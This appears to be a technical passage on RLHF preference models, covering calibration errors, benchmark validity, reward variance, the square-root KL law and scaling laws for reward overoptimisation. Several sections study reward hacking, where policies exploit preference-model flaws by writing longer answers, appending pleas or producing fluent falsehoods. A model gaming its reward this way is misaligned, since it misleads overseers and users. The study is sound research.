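Before training against their preference model, Bai and colleagues tested it on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model scored 86%, well above the human average of 75% that another team had reported. But it was confidently wrong on three pairs, each time scoring a polished, misleading answer above an honest but unhelpful one.

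The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the worse one, it claimed to have done the search and fluently explained the Electoral College, but said there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of them. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270. The preference model strongly favoured the false explanation.

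Bai and colleagues suggest that the preference model may have scored the fluent reply higher because people had written both replies, while the model was trained only on model-written text. The labels may also have contributed. The team did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and many crowdworkers might have chosen the fluent reply too. In that case, a calibration test against their labels would not reveal the error, so the test labels must come from people who check the claims.

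Preference models that score individual reasoning steps make similar errors. According to *Whether or Where?*, Bamba and colleagues altered reasoning steps in a test called PRM-BiasBench and found that fluent but corrupted steps can keep a high score.

Changing one feature of a text and comparing the preference model's scores can reveal a bias before a policy exploits it. Bai and colleagues tested for gender bias by scoring short dialogues that paired 76 occupations with gendered words. They compared the score change from "mother" to "father" with the change between words for the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend". The same-gender changes were at least as large, so they found no substantial bias. The same method works for length, web links or a closing plea for advice, with an innocuous rewording as the baseline, but it only finds biases that someone has thought to test.

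### What benchmark scores predict

Existing benchmarks test many abilities. RewardBench 2, for example, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. In most categories, the preference model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

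Questions with several right answers also test the size of the score differences. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", a good preference model should score all seven correct answers above any wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, training rewards a policy more for always giving the highest-scoring color, such as "red", than for avoiding mistakes.

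Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark predicts the quality of a policy's responses under best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 preference models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation may be lower for current policies, because the researchers sampled from a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They chose it because stronger models answered too many questions correctly for the choice among 16 responses to matter much.

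Reinforcement learning gave different results. They trained the same language model with PPO against 17 preference models, at λ = 0.05. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table gives the range of results in each group. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so results can only be compared within a column.

| Preference models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
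|---|---|---|---|
| 9 decent to good models, same lineage and prompts as the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 poor models, same lineage and prompts | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 models trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor result in PPO, but above about 50, a higher score brought no visible benefit. The three Llama-based preference models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting among the policy's responses, yet they hardly improved the policy in PPO. Tulu and Llama Instruct start from the same base model, but their different later training was enough to cause the mismatch. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring preference model to their own language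 model instead of using the published model directly.

For each of the nine preference models in the first row, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint over a range of training settings. A preference model that a policy would exploit later in the run can still look good by this measure, so the similar results don't show that the nine were equally safe.

Other studies found that general benchmarks poorly predict the results of reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best preference models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 preference models. Scores on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while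 scores on the study's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. Benchmarks may therefore predict results well when they test what the policy will be judged on.

A preference model's benchmark ranking does not always predict how well it will work in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether preference models can adapt to individual users, and its ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. The two older benchmarks in the comparison had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14.

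Benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a preference model will work in RLHF, partly because it doesn't show why the model chose correctly. *R-Align* (2026) studied preference models that write out their reasons before judging. Their accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with results after RLHF. The correlation rose to 0.95 for a score that also measured the quality of the reasons. Benchmarks can also miss a flaw that a policy exploits. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter preference model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The paper concluded that such weaknesses affected the outcome more than RewardBench scores did.

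### Accurate preference models that teach slowly

A preference model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use for training. Suppose it gives a policy's four usual answers correctly ordered scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, and gives −3 to gibberish that the policy never writes. Best-of-n would work perfectly because it needs only the ranking. Reinforcement learning would be very slow, because it raises a response's probability according to how far its score is above the policy's average, and these four scores are all almost exactly average.

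*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reward variance to measure how well a reward model separates a policy's responses. This is the average squared distance of a response's score from the policy's mean score on the same prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance under the reference policy, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The same bound holds for the gold reward and the proxy reward. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred without separating the responses any better, so different models' scores must be on the same scale before their variances are compared.

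To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several preference models and used another preference model for the gold reward. Some of the models they trained against were trained on the policy's own responses and others on the responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also built a model that ranked responses exactly as the gold model did but with smaller differences between scores.

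| Preference model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These figures come from only a handful of models, one of which was built to be accurate but to raise the gold reward slowly, so the negative correlation is not a general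 rule. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy became more important as training continued. With the proxies, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. More accurate models also usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. In a second experiment with public preference models, training against the model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the gold reward did not benefit because the model was inaccurate. The best preference model also depended on the starting policy, so a single benchmark ranking can't identify the best model for every policy.

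The table also shows why the test responses should come from the policy. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own responses. Training against models with this pattern gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking.

The Llama-based models barely improved the policy in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. Low variance may be the reason, or the policy may have moved towards responses that those models judged inaccurately.

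*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from variance to individual errors. Scoring a bad response slightly too low or too high usually does no harm if the score stays below the policy's average, because training will avoid the response anyway. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help. If the policy often gives that response, an accurate score may lead it to keep doing so for a long time before it finds something better. The researchers built versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each error does. These usually predicted results after RLHF better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

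They also proved that errors on responses the initial policy rarely gives have a negligible effect. The proof covers a simplified policy and a limited training time, and it requires these responses to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. A rare response whose score is far too high can therefore have almost no effect on a short run, but after a long run the policy may produce little else.

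### An acceptance checklist

- Check calibration on at least 500 pairs per bin, separately for each type of request. Rescale the scores if all the bins are off by the same factor.
- Have labellers compare high-scoring responses from the policy that will be trained. Postpone training, or plan a smaller divergence, if accuracy is clearly below what the score differences predict.
- Read the 50 largest errors with someone who checks facts. Reject the model if the same flaw appears repeatedly and a policy could easily reproduce it.
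- Use benchmarks to eliminate poor candidates, and choose among the rest by accuracy on the policy's own responses. Prefer a preference model that shares the policy's lineage and training prompts.
- Put the candidates' scores on one scale and measure their variance on the policy's responses. If an accurate model has very low variance, try it in a short run before committing to a long one.
- Plan further tests for the run itself, when the policy will write responses that none of these checks covered. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, found that the size of the policy's gradient is correlated with the preference model's accuracy.

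## Why reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence

During reinforcement learning, the proxy reward often rises almost linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence K, for much of the run, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. This relationship describes the proxy reward, not true quality. Fairly simple mathematics explains it and sets a limit on how much reward any training method can gain at a given divergence.

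### A straight line in Anthropic's runs

Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. They estimated the KL divergence, K, from each policy's samples during training and plotted the preference model's score against √K. Each policy's scores followed a roughly straight line, and the lines were roughly parallel, so differences in starting score persisted.

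The KL penalty can't have produced the square-root relationship. Bai and colleagues set the penalty coefficient λ to 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the policy's reward. They suspected they could have left it out.

The pattern had exceptions. Some of the smaller policies were unstable, and the team stopped several runs early. The preference model was probably less reliable on the smaller policies' text, because models with 52 billion parameters had generated nearly all of its training data. When each policy trained against a preference model of its own size, the lines were less regular, and the 52-billion-parameter preference model eventually gave the smaller policies poor scores.

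Bai and colleagues point out that a similar relation appears outside PPO, in Stiennon and colleagues' earlier results for a form of best-of-n sampling.

### The small-change argument

Bai and colleagues explain the line by supposing that training changes the policy only slightly. Write the new policy as

π(y) = π_ref(y)·(1 + ε·h(y)),

where h(y) describes which responses become more or less likely and ε is the size of the change. Probabilities must still add up to one, so h averages zero under the reference policy.

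1. The mean reward changes by ε·E[h·r], which equals ε·Cov(h, r). Twice the change therefore gives twice the gain.
2. The log-ratio of the two policies is log(1 + εh) ≈ εh − ε²h²/2. In its average over the new policy's responses, the term in ε vanishes because h averages zero. This leaves K ≈ ε²·Var(h)/2, so twice the change costs four times the divergence.
3. Solving the second result for ε and putting it into the first gives

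gain ≈ ρ·σ·√(2K),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy and ρ is the correlation between h and the reward.

The first step would fail if the reference policy already had the highest reward it could reach, because small changes would then bring no gain. Bai and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, since nobody has yet optimised the reference policy for this reward.

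The slope depends on how much the scores vary and on how closely the change in the policy follows the reward (ρ). A policy that also changes its wording in ways the preference model ignores has a low ρ, because those changes add divergence without raising the reward. This could be why Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation.

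To see how far the approximation holds, suppose the reference policy has only two responses, a bad one (score 0) and a good one (score 1), and gives each half the time, so that σ = 0.5.

| Share of good responses | Actual gain | K (nats) | σ√(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.59 |

The gain follows the straight line at first and falls below it well before K reaches one nat. RLHF runs often reach ten nats or more, where a typical response from the trained policy is tens of thousands of times more likely than under the reference policy. So for whole responses, it can't be literally true that most of RLHF stays in the small-change region, which is what Bai and colleagues concluded from their straight lines.

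The argument is more plausible for single tokens. Bai and colleagues limited responses to 32 tokens in these runs, so 16 nats averages half a nat per token in a full-length response. If the reward is roughly the sum of many small effects of individual word choices, the argument can hold for each choice even when the response as a whole has changed a great deal. A sum of many small, independent effects also tends towards a normal distribution, for which the square-root law holds for changes of any size.

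### When scores follow a normal distribution

Suppose that the reference policy's scores for a prompt are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/λ), so the density of its scores is proportional to

exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/λ).

Completing the square turns this into a normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/λ. The tilt therefore raises the mean score by σ²/λ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal standard deviations is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here is

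K = σ²/(2λ²).

Eliminating λ gives

gain = σ·√(2K).

At 2 nats the gain in reward is √(2 × 2) = 2 standard deviations, and at 8 nats it is √(2 × 8) = 4, so the first 2 nats add as much reward as the next 6. A developer would go from 2 nats to 8 by halving λ from σ/2 to σ/4.

Other methods gain slightly less reward for the same divergence. A simple one is to sample until a response falls within a chosen set. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives its divergence as minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so keeping only the top e⁻² ≈ 13.5% of responses produces a divergence of 2 nats.

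| Method, for normally distributed scores | Gain at 2 nats | Gain at 8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | 2.0σ | 4.0σ |
| Best-of-n (n = 19 and n ≈ 8,100) | 1.8σ | 3.8σ |
| Keeping only the top 13.5% or 0.03% | 1.6σ | 3.7σ |

With many prompts, σ² is the variance of scores on the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It excludes score differences between easy and hard prompts, because the policy can't choose its prompts. Razin and colleagues linked this average to the speed of training, so when it is low, reward rises less for a given KL divergence and training is also slower.

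Gao and colleagues' measurements of K also fit this explanation. Without a penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. An idealised algorithm that multiplied each response's probability by the same small power of exp(r) at every step would do the same, because t steps would tilt the distribution t times as strongly as one step.

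Exact formulas exist for scores that are not normal. *BRAT* (2026) considers the tilted policies between the reference policy and the final one and writes V(τ) for the variance of their scores, where τ is the strength of the tilt and runs from 0 to 1/λ. Then

gain = ∫ V(τ) dτ and K = ∫ τ·V(τ) dτ.

For a normal distribution, V(τ) is always σ², and the integrals give the results above. If the variance shrinks as the tilt gets stronger, the line bends downwards, as in the example with two responses, where the policy eventually gives the good response every time. If the variance grows because the tilt makes rare responses with very high scores more likely, the line bends upwards.

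### A limit for every training method

The expression σ√(2K) is also an upper bound. The first section's formula for the penalised objective implies that every policy satisfies

E[r] ≤ λ·K + λ·log Z

for every positive λ, because the divergence it leaves out is never negative. Suppose also that the reward is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. In symbols, E[exp(t(r − μ))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t, with the average taken over the reference policy's responses. Setting t = 1/λ then gives

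gain ≤ λ·K + σ²/(2λ).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give essentially this proof in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trace the square root to Russo and Zou's 2016 work on the bias that arises when analysts choose what to report after seeing the data.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* had proved the same bound in 2024. The paper stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. Only a reward with heavier tails can raise the limit. For one such class, sub-gamma rewards, the bound gains an extra term proportional to K. The paper presents a reference policy with heavier-tailed rewards as one way to improve on the square root. This is risky if the highest scores are often errors, because *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty can fail completely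 when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

The σ in the bound can be much larger than the standard deviation of a sample of scores. In the first section's three-response example, the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.60, so the normal formula gives a maximum gain of 1.67 at 3.83 nats. The tilted policy gained 3.24 because it put more probability on the rare response C, whose score was far too high. If a run gains more than σ√(2K), with σ measured on the reference policy, high scores must be more common under that policy than a normal distribution would predict, and someone should read the responses that received them.

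Bai and colleagues guessed in 2022 that their straight lines might be an upper bound on the reward at a given divergence. A limit of this shape does exist if the reward is sub-Gaussian, but its slope depends on the reference policy's scores, whereas the slopes of their lines came from particular PPO runs. A more efficient method could therefore achieve a higher reward than those runs. For example, when Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, although its gold reward did not measurably improve.

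### What independent noise does to true quality

In the simplest case, the proxy reward is the true value plus the preference model's error, where the two are independent and both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy rewards then partly selects for positive errors. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects.

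Among responses with the same proxy reward, the average true value is

E[true | proxy] = E[true] + f·(proxy − E[proxy]), with f = Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)).

Tilting and best-of-n change how often each score occurs but not the mix of responses at each score. The gain in true value is therefore always f times the gain in proxy reward. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for the true value and 0.6 for the noise. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of 1, f is 0.64, and the preference model ranks about 80% of random pairs correctly.

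| K | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true value | Gain with a perfect preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 2.0 | 1.28 | 1.6 |
| 8 nats | 4.0 | 2.56 | 3.2 |

Under the square-root law, even a large amount of noise of this kind would only make the true value rise more slowly with √K, never fall. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward peak and then fall, and conclude that their preference models' errors either had a different distribution or were not just noise.

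Calibration can remove the gap between the first two columns of gains. Multiplying all the preference model's scores by 0.64 would make the predicted gain equal the true gain. The policy would still do worse than with a perfect preference model at the same divergence, because rescaling doesn't change which responses score highest.

The start of the line does not depend on normal distributions. According to an identity in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), the gain in true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the factor by which the tilt changes each response's probability. For a weak tilt, this becomes

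gain in true value ≈ ρ·σ_true·√(2K),

where ρ is now the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses. Any preference model with a positive correlation will improve a tilted policy at first. In the three-response example the correlation is positive, and true quality did rise under the weak tilt. It fell under the strong one because the largest error was on the response with the highest score, which independent noise would not produce.

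PPO might not keep the fraction f constant, even if the errors look like noise in the reference policy's responses, because the policy can learn to exploit the same error in every response. For example, it can end every response with a plea because that raises the score.

### Where the straight line fails

Gao and colleagues also found that proxy reward was roughly linear in √K, but less neatly. The curves bent at low divergence, and preference models that were very small or trained on very little data were occasionally outliers. The researchers had less success predicting proxy reward than gold reward. They could not extrapolate proxy reward satisfactorily with a straight line, and the kind of curve that fitted the gold reward underestimated proxy reward at high divergences.

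For best-of-n, the plot of proxy reward against √K bent slightly downwards. Normally distributed scores would make it bend very slightly upwards, since the expected gain rises from 92% of σ√(2K) at n = 16 to 94% at n = 1,000. The scores therefore probably had a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution. Drawing the same response more than once could also contribute, because the usual formula for K then gives too high a value.

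The result can vary between runs and methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trained policies on summarisation and dialogue, using PPO and an alternative algorithm with a range of penalty coefficients. At the end of training, policies with a higher K did not always have a higher reward, which the paper attributes to considerable noise in training. A developer who fits a line to the final points of three or four runs could easily get the slope wrong.

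*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) plotted reward against K for ordinary reinforcement learning and for a method that also evolves the prompts. On three of its four tasks, the combined method reached the same reward at a lower K. On the fourth, mathematics, the two curves coincided. The paper attributes this to the starting model for mathematics being worse at following instructions and so benefiting less from the evolved prompts, but it did not test this with a better model.

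The law is least useful for training on problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, so the reward can't rise above 1. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, a policy that gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, has a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats and already earns the maximum reward. Real runs diverge much further from the reference policy, because learning to reason at length changes most of the text. *DAPO* removes the KL penalty for this reason.

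### Forecasting a large run from a small one

Bai and colleagues hoped that the linear relation between reward and the square root of the KL divergence would make reinforcement learning more predictable. Within one run, for example, a policy that has gained one point of reward at 4 nats should reach a gain of two points at about 16 nats.

They also proposed using a small policy to predict the score of a large one. Suppose the small policy starts with a score of −1 and reaches 1 at 16 nats, while the large policy starts at 0.5. If their lines of score against the square root of the KL divergence are parallel, the large policy should also gain 2 points by 16 nats and reach 2.5.

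However, the lines need not be parallel, because the slope depends on how much each policy's scores vary and how efficiently training uses the divergence, and both can change with size. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started with a higher gold reward but gained less before its peak, which came at almost the same K. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both, so the larger policy's proxy reward must have risen less too. In this case, a forecast from the smaller policy would have been too high. The larger policy also had a lower K after the same number of steps, so a developer would have to forecast the divergence as well as the reward.

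Measuring σ on the large policy should improve the forecast and requires only samples, not training. If σ was 1 for the small policy, its gain of 2 points at 16 nats was 35% of the limit σ√(2K) ≈ 5.7. If σ is only 0.8 for the large policy and it also reaches 35% of its limit, it gains 1.6 points and its final score is 2.1 instead of 2.5. A short training run can then show whether the large policy reaches a similar fraction of its limit.

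Later work on reasoning tasks supports the idea that gains from reinforcement learning can be forecast, but it measures progress by compute, data or training steps and doesn't test for parallel lines in √K. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics. It reports that the fit reliably predicted the results of a 72-billion-parameter model, and that the rest of a run could be reliably predicted from its early steps. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single direction dominates the changes in a model's weights, which made it possible to extrapolate later gains from early checkpoints.

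*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that slopes are equal. Across 13 model sizes, from 20 million to 2 billion parameters, the rate of improvement with reinforcement-learning compute correlated at 0.84 with the log of the number of pretraining tokens. For the same number of tokens, larger models improved slightly faster. A small model pretrained on much less text than a large one may therefore be a poor guide to the large model's slope.

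Bai and colleagues' most speculative suggestion was that the straight part of the curve might correspond to training that only makes existing behaviour more frequent, rather than teaching new skills. But the shape of the curve alone can't distinguish the two. In the example with two responses, the curve bends although the policy learns nothing new, and with normally distributed scores it stays straight however far the policy moves.

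They also hoped that more predictable training would help detect unexpected behaviour. A sudden departure from the line is worth investigating, but a straight line is no evidence that training is going well, because a policy that exploits the preference model at a steady rate will also produce one.

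## Predicting where true quality peaks and falls

The proxy reward can keep rising after true quality has started to fall, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training. Finding the peak requires a separate measure of quality at many points along the run. This is expensive with human labellers, because neighbouring points differ so little that each needs many comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a preference model, which let them trace whole curves and fit formulas to them. The formulas predict the KL divergence at which quality peaks, but they are based on models from 2022 and on a preference model's scores rather than human judgements.

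### A preference model in place of people

The experiment used the set-up of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model served as the gold model. There were four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher.
2. Proxy preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers held out the other 10,000 to measure the proxies' loss.
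3. The researchers optimised policies with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using PPO or best-of-n.
4. The gold model scored the resulting responses at many points, but these scores had no influence on the optimisation.

Each label marked one response as better even when the two were nearly tied, which left the proxies miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues corrected this afterwards by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit the probabilities implied by the gold scores. They also scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. They ran PPO without a KL penalty except in one comparison, where the penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping would.

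Results for individual prompts are erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. In one example, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among the smaller policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave an answer about tornadoes that the proxy scored nearly four times as high, but its gold score was only −0.34.

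### Two formulas and their peaks

With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, the curves are

R = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

R = d·(α − β·log d) for PPO.

Both curves would be straight lines in d if β were zero, and a positive β bends them down. The average gain per unit of d falls by β each time d grows by one under best-of-n, but each time d grows by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 under PPO, so the PPO curve bends much more gently at large divergences. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each method, so a developer can't use one method's values for the other.

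The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β).

(Gao and colleagues label a plot of predicted maximum scores with α/(2β), but this is the peak's location, not its height.)

For PPO the slope is α − β·log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), or K = exp(2α/β − 2).

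At that point α − β·log d equals β, so the height is β·d.

The PPO peak is very sensitive to β because β appears inside an exponential. The following values are illustrative, with α = 1 throughout.

| β | K at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | K at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.8 | 148 nats |
| 0.35 | 41 nats | 2.2 | 303 nats |
| 0.30 | 106 nats | 3.1 | 786 nats |

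In RL, reducing β by a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.30, moves the peak to more than five times the divergence. For best-of-n, the same proportional reduction multiplies the peak divergence by only 1.8. But each extra nat needs nearly three times as many samples, so even this smaller increase can put the peak out of reach. With α = 1, for example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 nats (about 1,400 samples) to 11.1 nats (about 180,000 samples).

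The formulas also give how far the gold reward falls below its maximum when optimisation stops short of the peak or goes past it. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gold reward as a fraction of its maximum is x(1 − log x) for PPO and x(2 − x) for best-of-n, whatever the coefficients.

| Divergence K | PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak value | 85% | 75% |
| Half the peak value | 95% | 91% |
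| Twice the peak value | 92% | 83% |
| Four times the peak value | 61% | 0% |

Under either formula, overshooting the peak by a given factor lowers true quality more than stopping short of it by the same factor. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore aim below the best estimate.

### Fitting the curve and predicting ahead

Dividing both formulas by d shows that R/d falls linearly with d under best-of-n and with log d under PPO, so linear regression gives α as the intercept and β as the size of the downward slope.

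In principle, two measurements are enough to predict the peak. Suppose a PPO policy has gained 1.00 in gold reward at 1 nat and 1.45 at 4 nats. The line through these points has β ≈ 0.40 and predicts a peak at about 21 nats. If the second gain is 1.50 instead, β is about 0.36 and the predicted peak is at about 35 nats. An error of 0.05 in one early measurement therefore moves the predicted peak by about 14 nats. A reliable forecast needs many measurements, including some well along the curve.

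The best evidence for the formulas is that one of them predicted results Gao and colleagues had not yet seen. They settled on the best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the gold rewards up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This was a fairly short extrapolation, because using sixty times as many samples increased d, the square root of the KL divergence, by only 30%.

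For PPO, the researchers fitted the curve to the early part of each run and compared the extrapolated curve with the rest of the run. This test is weaker because they chose the formula after seeing such runs.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a logarithm in its PPO formula because it fitted well; no theory predicts it. The curve's slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula is best treated as a summary of the middle and later parts of a run. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse. The paper also tests d·(α − β·d^γ), which has a third coefficient, γ. The best fits had a small γ, which makes this curve almost the same as the logarithmic one.

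### What moves the peak

To study the effect of proxy size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, the coefficients α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. For PPO, a single α worked for every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew.

A developer could therefore measure β with several small preference models and predict the peak for a larger one. Along such a trend, further increases in size raise the peak divergence by larger factors. In the illustrative PPO table, β falls in equal steps of 0.05, but the first step doubles the peak divergence and the second multiplies it by 2.6. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because β would eventually reach zero and the formula would then have no peak.

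The effect of data was less regular. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend. Gao and colleagues offer no formula for them. Aouad and colleagues set out to provide one in 2026.

Policy size had little effect on where true quality peaked, although the researchers had thought that a 6-billion-parameter policy might exploit the proxy sooner than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. One possible explanation they give is that RLHF can be seen as Bayesian updating with the initial policy as the prior, so a larger policy might only model the human demonstrations better, without putting more optimisation pressure on the proxy.

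Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists this among its limitations. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) repeats the caveat in its review of the field and cites a contrasting result for methods such as DPO, where a larger policy over-optimised less.

### Why PPO and best-of-n need separate curves

PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve true quality and to over-optimise. So if true quality peaks at 6 nats under best-of-n, a developer can't conclude that PPO should also stop at 6 nats with the same preference model.

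Best-of-n always chooses among responses generated by the initial policy, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Some of PPO's movement away from the initial policy may have nothing to do with the reward. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal with little KL divergence.

PPO and best-of-n look more alike when proxy reward replaces divergence on the horizontal axis, but they still differ. PPO initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, then reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-n. Comparing preference models with a best-of-n test still takes little compute, but predicting the PPO peak requires measurements from PPO runs.

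### What the coefficients may measure

Gao and colleagues connect α and β with two kinds of error in the preference model. If the errors are independent noise, true quality rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. In the earlier example of normally distributed noise, the proxy reward rises by 1.41 per unit of d and true quality by 0.91, so the best-of-n formula has α = 0.91 and β = 0. The difference between the two slopes is the part of the proxy reward's gain that comes from selecting noise.

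The researchers attribute β mostly to failures outside the training distribution, which they call extremal Goodhart. In the preference model's training data, longer answers might always be better, so the model learns to reward length. A policy can then write answers far longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. They had seen this problem in other InstructGPT experiments. On this view, β falls with size because larger preference models score unfamiliar responses more reliably.

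This account fits the fall in true quality well, but it is harder to explain why α for PPO stays constant as the proxy grows. A more accurate preference model should raise true quality faster from the start, so α should increase with proxy size. However, the PPO formula is unreliable near d = 0. Its α is the predicted gain at 1 nat, where log d is zero, so it may not measure noise at all.

Both formulas also predict that quality falls without limit as the divergence grows, but if there is a worst possible response, the actual curves must eventually flatten. Gao and colleagues say their results don't cover a policy that deliberately manipulates the preference model. They consider the models in their experiments too weak to do this, and warn that the trends may not hold for more capable ones.

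### The same curve without a separate preference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without first training a preference model. It relies on the formula for the tilted policy, in which a response's reward equals λ·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO treats the policy as the optimum for some reward and adjusts it until that implicit reward fits the comparisons. If labellers preferred response A to response B, the difference in implicit reward is

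m = λ·log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − λ·log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

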